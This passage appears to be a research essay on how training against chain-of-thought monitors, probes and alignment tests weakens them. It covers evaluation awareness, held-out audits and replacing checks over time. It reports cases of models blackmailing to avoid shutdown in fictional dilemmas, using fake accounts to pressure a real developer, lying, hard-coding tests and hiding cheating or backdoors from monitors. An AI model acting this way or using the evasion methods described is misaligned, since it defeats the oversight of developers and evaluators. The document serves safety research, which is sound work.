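To separate the causes, a developer would have to train two copies of the same pretrained model, changing only whether graders can see the reasoning. Both copies would then need to be tested for unwritten reasoning, control and how often their reasoning mentions known misbehaviour. Google's two runs come closest to this, and they suggest that a penalty on reasoning can do considerable damage by itself. But the work on perplexity suggests that removing every such penalty would not stop the decline.

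### Models that suspect a test

A check also weakens if models recognise it and change their behaviour in response. In one of the Institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

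A model that considers the possibility may not believe it, and may act no differently even if it does. But when the model raises the question in 96% of runs, the developer can hardly find out whether doing so changes its behavior. Out of 500 runs, there would be only about 20 where the model didn't raise the question, too few for a useful comparison.

Suppose a misaligned model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs and 10% of real tasks, it misbehaves in only 2% of the evaluation runs but 45% of the real tasks.

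OpenAI met this problem in an earlier project, when it trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of o3's test runs and from 8.7% to 0.3% of o4-mini's. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. If o3 acted covertly only when it didn't suspect a test, this could explain the whole drop only if the share of runs without suspicion fell about thirtyfold, for example from 90% to 3%. That would have been an extreme change at the time, but the figure for Mythos 5.2 shows that a model can now be that suspicious, so evaluators can no longer dismiss this explanation as far-fetched.

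During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the evaluation, to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the change reflects improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. A drop in bad behaviour on the evaluation fits both explanations equally well.

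Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers had similar but less pronounced problems.

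A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept its claim that nobody real is involved, and an evaluator may dismiss an attack as the model playing along with an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning says that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, because a model that expects to be watched has a reason to behave well even if it would otherwise behave badly.

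### A model rejected after its alignment tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to improve on GPT-6 Astra particularly in working without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

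In this decision, OpenAI used its alignment tests for selection. The failure was informative, even though a pass might not have been. It showed that OpenAI's training had not taught GPT-6.1 Astra to pass these tests reliably, and that if the model suspected it was being tested, the suspicion did not stop it from misbehaving.

The case is also relevant to the objection that discarding models costs too much, since a leading developer gave up a planned release of what it expected to be a better product. But shelving a model can cost less than starting again, because the company can keep the weights and train them further.

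If a successor model passes the same tests, what that pass means will depend on how OpenAI used the failures. The pass keeps most of its value as evidence if the developers changed their approach without drawing on the test results. It can lose some of that value if they only read the failures and adjusted the training data or the rewards, and much of it if they trained on the failed cases or with the graders that detected them.

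Jain explained why OpenAI rejected the model, but not which of these courses the company took afterwards. To judge a successor's passing result, outsiders would need to know whether its training used the test cases, the graders or transcripts of the failures in any way. They would also need to know how many other candidates had failed first, and how the successor did on tests whose results had not guided any of the changes.

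## Which checks to train on and which to hold back

A successor to GPT-6.1 Astra could pass OpenAI's tests because the company fixed the model, or because it trained the model on those tests until they no longer detected misbehaviour. Every developer faces this trade-off because there are only so many ways to look for misbehaviour. Each one can be used in training, where it may improve the model, or held back to show whether the model has improved. The argument over which to hold back sharpened in early 2026, when critics accused the interpretability company Goodfire of planning to help leading developers train on their models' internals. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* compares ordinary training to a control system without feedback, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and start again, but cannot steer the model during training.

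### The case against training on inspection tools

Mowshowitz would never train on the tools that people use to inspect a model, partly because such training seems to work at first. If a monitor's flags reduce a model's reward, the model first learns to avoid the penalty by not cheating, and learns to fool the monitor only under much more pressure. Promising early results, like those in OpenAI's coding experiment, encourage the developer to continue. The developer also benefits immediately from a model that looks aligned, while much of the later harm falls on other people.

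John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), objects to training on outputs as well. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that rewarding a model according to people's judgements of its outputs likewise fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. One network that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which looked like grasping to a human observer. Engineers usually improve a design by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that, which works less well when training hides the problems.

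A commenter replied that if training on outputs fixes some problems and hides others, it could still determine whether alignment succeeds when the problem is moderately hard. Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible problems whether or not safety researchers help them. That is a reason for researchers to work on something else, but it doesn't settle whether developers should give up a kind of training that all the leading methods rely on. Wentworth proposes instead to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the desired goal into it directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers this much less likely to work, partly because a model that keeps learning would keep changing the weights that hold the goal.

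### The case for treating internals like any other proxy

Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, also starts from the fact that all training rewards some proxy for good behaviour, but draws the opposite conclusion. By convention, developers may train on outputs but not on reasoning, and hardly anyone trains on internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this and thinks the open questions are empirical. Some properties may also be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He adds that training tends to find the easiest way to get the reward, so a probe has to be very robust only if a model cannot succeed at its task honestly.

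Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, argued that there is a reason for the convention. A developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the model's reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still inspect its activations. But if a developer trains on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is no deeper level left to inspect. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until somebody proves that it causes obfuscation. He thinks the burden should instead be on proving that it doesn't.

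Nanda replied that a model's internals can be checked in many ways, so if linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or other tools may still work. He also questioned how much there was to lose, because he knew of no lie detector he trusted.

The experiments support parts of both positions. Nanda feared that refitting a probe throughout training would make a model unreadable to any probe, but new probes still worked on Qwen3-14B after such training. In that test, the researchers had told the model to lie, so the result does not address Schoen's concern about models that deceive without being told to.

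### Rewards, gradients and an analogy with the brain

The damage may depend on whether training can act on the activations directly. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review published in July 2026 by a researcher at the safety group Aether, explains the difference using *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. Suppose that a response y earns R(y) = r(y) − λp(y), where r is the reward for the task, p is a probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the probe reads the model in training, a change in the weights can affect the average reward in two ways:

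∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] − λ E[∇p(y)]

E is the average over the model's responses, ∇ is the gradient, and π(y) is the probability of a response. The first term makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The second lowers the probe's score by changing the activations behind each response without changing its text. Standard reinforcement learning for language models computes only the first term. A penalty in the reward can therefore teach a model to write something different, but it does not directly teach the model to write the same thing with different activations.

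Models can still evade the probe by what they write. In Taufeeque and colleagues' coding tasks, some models went on hard-coding the expected test results but described this as good engineering, or submitted the hack and then admitted it. Such text could get a low probe score even when the original model read it. Larger probe and KL penalties made training much more likely to produce an honest model. When both penalties were high enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models trained where cheating brought no advantage.

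Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, unless interpretability tools someday become good enough to catch every problematic thought. But it argues that the human brain already contains a version of the technique. A person can feel bad merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. In Byrnes's account, this reward changes what people want, while prediction errors change what they believe, so the reward doesn't directly push beliefs into a form that the brain's own detector would miss.

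Byrnes later added the correction that if an AI built this way happened upon a form of deception that did not set off the detector, the reward would reinforce it. The same is true of a probe score in a language model's reward, and the models that learned to justify their hard-coding are an example. A second difficulty is that current language models do not store beliefs and desires separately. A commenter suggested applying such rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a model has such weights.

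### Dividing the checks

Most of these positions are compatible with a rule that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He insists that developers keep at least one test they never train on, and that they never train on anything similar to it. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for this test, though he sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on reasoning.

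The essay recommends dividing the available checks between training and evaluation, but suggests that a developer with enough different checks might be able to train on all of them. A commenter objected that developers need a held-out test to tell whether training has produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The author agreed that held-out tests are good to have, but might accept more overlap between the evaluation and training checks if this made training much more effective. The author pointed out that parents don't often avoid teaching children to behave well in some situations just to test whether the rest of their upbringing worked. But parents can watch a child for years in situations they did not arrange, which weakens the analogy.

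In its review, Aether accepts Kokotajlo's rule and prefers training on probes to training on monitors of reasoning. A developer can later fit new probes on other data or layers, whereas all monitors of reasoning read the same text and fail together if the model stops writing down its plans. People can also read the reasoning themselves, which they cannot do with activations. This argument depends on probes failing somewhat independently of one another, and Aether was still studying how far they do.

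### Training on examples and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for keeping a separate audit. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, an engineer is about to shut the model down, and the model can blackmail the engineer over an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned it on several kinds of data to see which would lower this rate.

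The researchers first generated dilemmas similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted temptation. Training on these helped surprisingly little. They then had the model write responses with an extra instruction, such as to value transparency and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses more often explained why the harmful option was wrong, and training on them worked much better.

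In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or escaping oversight, and asks the AI for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Harmful choices |
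|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models are indistinguishable on the three tests. Anthropic also ran an automated audit of a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best of all in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

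Released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the fine-tuning experiment is better evidence.

The data differed in more than its subject, because the researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice as a last step to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, so advice that hadn't been rewritten hardly helped. The advice was also not entirely independent of the tests. The process that generated it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, and they compared many datasets by their scores on the same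 three tests. Because the tests helped to select the data, the audit is the more convincing result.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in experiments on a smaller model the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect any of this to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

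Wentworth could cite the first of these datasets as an example of training that hides a problem, but Anthropic found the problem because it had a second check. The results also support a suggestion in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that when a monitor catches misbehaviour, the developer can have a model describe it in general terms, extract a principle and train on that instead of penalising the behaviour. The developer could then keep the original cases for testing.

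### Monitors that never enter training

The simplest proposal is to never use certain monitors in training. The developer gives up some improvement, as OpenAI's coding experiment showed, but keeps a check that training has not directly pushed the model to evade.

Such a ban is hard to enforce. Even if gradients are blocked from the chain of thought, selection pressure remains, as a joke reproduced by Mowshowitz points out. Fixing flaws that the monitor found is one indirect way to shape the reasoning, and OpenAI listed others. If users can see the reasoning, their ratings will partly reflect it, and training a model to follow usage policies may also shape it. Users like to see the reasoning, which gives the developer a commercial reason to make it presentable. Mowshowitz suggests leaving the reasoning alone and having a separate system decide whether to display it.

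To notice a leak, a developer needs cases of known misbehaviour, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. If the monitor catches fewer of these cases after a stage of training, either the ban has failed or something else has weakened the monitor. According to Aether's review, *The Obfuscation Atlas* gives an example of the second. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models to write programs in a setting that rewarded hard-coding, with no penalty from any probe. Before this training, general deception probes separated cheating from honest work with an area under the curve of about 0.99. Afterwards, they scored between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe fitted to examples from the task scored 1.00.

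The information was therefore still in the activations, but the old probes no longer detected it. Over the same training, the share of responses that endorsed hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models may have come to represent cheating as honest work, in which case there would be no deception to detect. A developer can compare an old probe with a newly fitted one to tell whether the check is out of date or the model has become unreadable, but this requires labelled cases from the new task.

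### Detectors with unrelated failures

Several different detectors may be harder for a model to evade than any one of them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors into code while evading monitors. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise more sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When the model was trained against both monitors at once, it could no longer use its reasoning to insert backdoors more successfully without alerting the monitor that saw the reasoning.

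Using both monitors in training leaves neither for evaluation, so a developer needs more detectors, each of which costs money to build and run. The developer also needs to know whether the detectors' failures are related. They can test this directly by training models with known misbehaviour against one detection method, then measuring how much of the misbehaviour disappears and how much worse the other methods become at catching the rest. Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full, although some studies have trained against one kind of monitor and then tested another.

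*AuditBench* comes close. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models against one detection method, direct questioning. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote them so that they revealed nothing. The researchers trained half of the models only on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half both on the rewritten answers and to avoid the original confessions, which made those models more secretive.

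An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each behaviour. It could always talk to the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. For models that had learned from documents, the table shows how the stronger training against confession affected other methods.

| Method | After the milder training | After the stronger training |
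|---|---|---|
| Tools that read or alter activations, compared with conversation alone | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| Having the model continue many plain texts, outside the format of a conversation | 86.6% identified | 82.6% identified |

Training a model not to confess can weaken even tools that don't involve asking for a confession, some far more than others. The plain-text method stayed so effective partly because these models had learned their behaviour from plain text. With models that had learned from conversations, its advantage was smaller and largely disappeared after the stronger training. The investigator never audited versions that had not been trained against confession, so the full loss could be larger than these figures.

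A developer can look for leaks by comparing the detectors. If a detector used in training raises fewer alarms while a held-out one raises as many as before, the model has probably learned to evade the first. On known cases, the developer can also count how often all the detectors miss the same case. Two detectors that each miss 20% of cases would both miss 4% if their failures were independent, so if both miss 15%, the second adds very little.

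### Replacing checks over time

A developer can also stop using a check once models may have learned it in training. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog shows why this is useful. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but researchers still found concerning behaviour in new simulated workplaces, such as agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

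The main drawback of changing the test every year is that a developer cannot tell whether this year's model is more honest than last year's. The developer also has to validate each new test against confirmed cases. New tests become less reliable as soon as developers begin to repair the failures they reveal.

If a model scores higher on the old test than on the new one, the old test may have leaked, but the new test may also be harder. The developer can check for a difference in difficulty by running both tests on an earlier model that trained on neither. If the earlier model scores 80% on each, and the current one scores 98% on the old test and 82% on the new one, most of the gain on the old test did not carry over to the new one.

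*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who proposes a stricter routine. Developers would scrutinize each model in proportion to the number of rounds of adjustment it had gone through, much as statisticians demand stronger evidence from someone who has tested many hypotheses. They would also keep a set of tools that they never train on, and stop the whole process if any of these raised an alarm.

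### Outside evaluators with private tests

A developer cannot train on a test it has never seen. Giving the test to an outside organisation also guards against internal accidents, like those that exposed models' reasoning to graders at OpenAI and Anthropic, and against a company's temptation to interpret its own results generously.

Evaluators need enough access to a model to reach a reliable verdict. *AuditBench* describes two earlier exercises in which people searched for planted faults. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its rewards. In the other, evaluators who could only converse with the models could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Such exercises depend on skilled people, who cannot repeat them once they know the answer. An automated investigator can repeat them, but the developer might obtain a similar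 one and train against it.

The results of a private test also reveal some of its content, especially if the developer receives transcripts of the failures. But a pass or fail result alone gives the developer little idea of what to fix. The reusable holdout is a compromise for large tests, because it limits how much each result reveals about the test. Evaluators who run tests on a developer's own servers also expose their questions, unless the developer agrees not to store or study them.

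The evaluator can check for leaks by withholding some questions from all developers. If a model does much better on questions from earlier rounds than on comparable withheld ones, the earlier questions have probably influenced training. A private test may also have leaked if a model can supply details of it that the prompt leaves out. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this with the hidden requirements of a public test.

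### Rejecting a model instead of patching it

MacDermott's argument favours discarding a model that fails and trying a different approach. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* would apply this most strictly to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It is more open to training away careless work and reward hacking, where a mistake is easier to see and correct.

A developer has options between penalising misbehaviour and restarting training. One is to train a model with no safeguards, remove the attempts in which it cheated and train a second model on the rest. In one study the essay cites, the second model still cheated, perhaps because the remaining attempts carried subtle traces of the first model's habits. Returning to a version from before the misbehaviour began avoids this problem, but the developer has to know when it began and pay to repeat the training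 from that point.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different compromise. Developers would train on interpretability tools only in a final stage, after all capabilities training is finished. They would run their evaluations on the version from just before this stage, trust the final model no more than that version, and release both equally widely. The tools would stay useful for judging the earlier version. But a good result for that version is reassuring about the final model only if the last stage did no harm, and developers cannot use the tools from that stage to confirm this.

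When a model's reasoning has already become uninformative, repairing it may take less work than starting again. Bakker and Anwar developed an extra training stage and measured how much it could recover, starting with a Qwen model that had learned to pass visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning.

| Version of the model | Cheating flagged | Other attempts flagged | Attempts that passed the hidden tests |
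|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| After the extra stage | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

Before the repair, the monitor flagged cheating less often than it flagged other attempts. Afterwards, it was almost ten times as likely to flag an attempt that involved cheating as one that didn't. With a simpler version of the extra stage, the share of cheating flagged rose to 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of other attempts. The full method also reduced cheating, but the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the cheating that remained, so a developer who still had an undamaged earlier version might prefer to return to it.

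Using a test to reject candidate models makes the test less informative, though more slowly than training on it does. A developer can detect this by keeping a record of every candidate. If successive candidates improve on the test used to reject them but not on a test that has never influenced a decision, the developer has been selecting for performance on the first test.

### What developers have promised

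In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety. They urged developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. They did not ask for a complete ban on training that affects reasoning.

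OpenAI's own recommendation, from March 2025, also does not rule out weak pressure, since it advises against "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning of leading models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points to deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching models to reason about safety rules. In its reinforcement learning stage, at least as OpenAI first described it, the judge that scores a response does not see the reasoning. But in an earlier stage, the model learns to imitate reasoning that refers to the rules, so training does shape the content of the reasoning.

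The essay's author thinks this is probably harmless, because the reasoning and the answer are both supposed to follow the rules. A commenter who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training was less sure. Those versions did not repeat odd phrases to the extreme degree that made the released model's reasoning hard to read. The commenter acknowledged that this does not prove deliberative alignment caused the change, but OpenAI kept using the method without publishing evidence that it preserved monitorability.

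Anthropic takes a similar position. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, has said that the judge in its alignment training does not see the chain of thought, although technical faults have broken this separation more than once. Google cites its misplaced penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. All three companies aim to keep such penalties out of training, but each has reported accidentally exposing a model's reasoning to a reward signal.

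Commercial pressure could also change these policies. Kokotajlo, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, expected companies to find that models perform better when they reason in a form that people can't read. Companies could then abandon readable reasoning, fall behind competitors, or agree with other developers and governments that everyone will keep it, possibly with the help of regulation. He expected most to abandon it. Mowshowitz was less sure that the technology would develop this way, and argued that companies have a selfish reason to keep reasoning readable because customers need models they can trust.

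A law that only prohibited training on reasoning would solve only part of the problem, because better pretraining already lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Regulators could instead require a minimum detection rate on known misbehaviour. But developers would then optimise for that rate, so the regulator would have to keep the test cases private and renew them.
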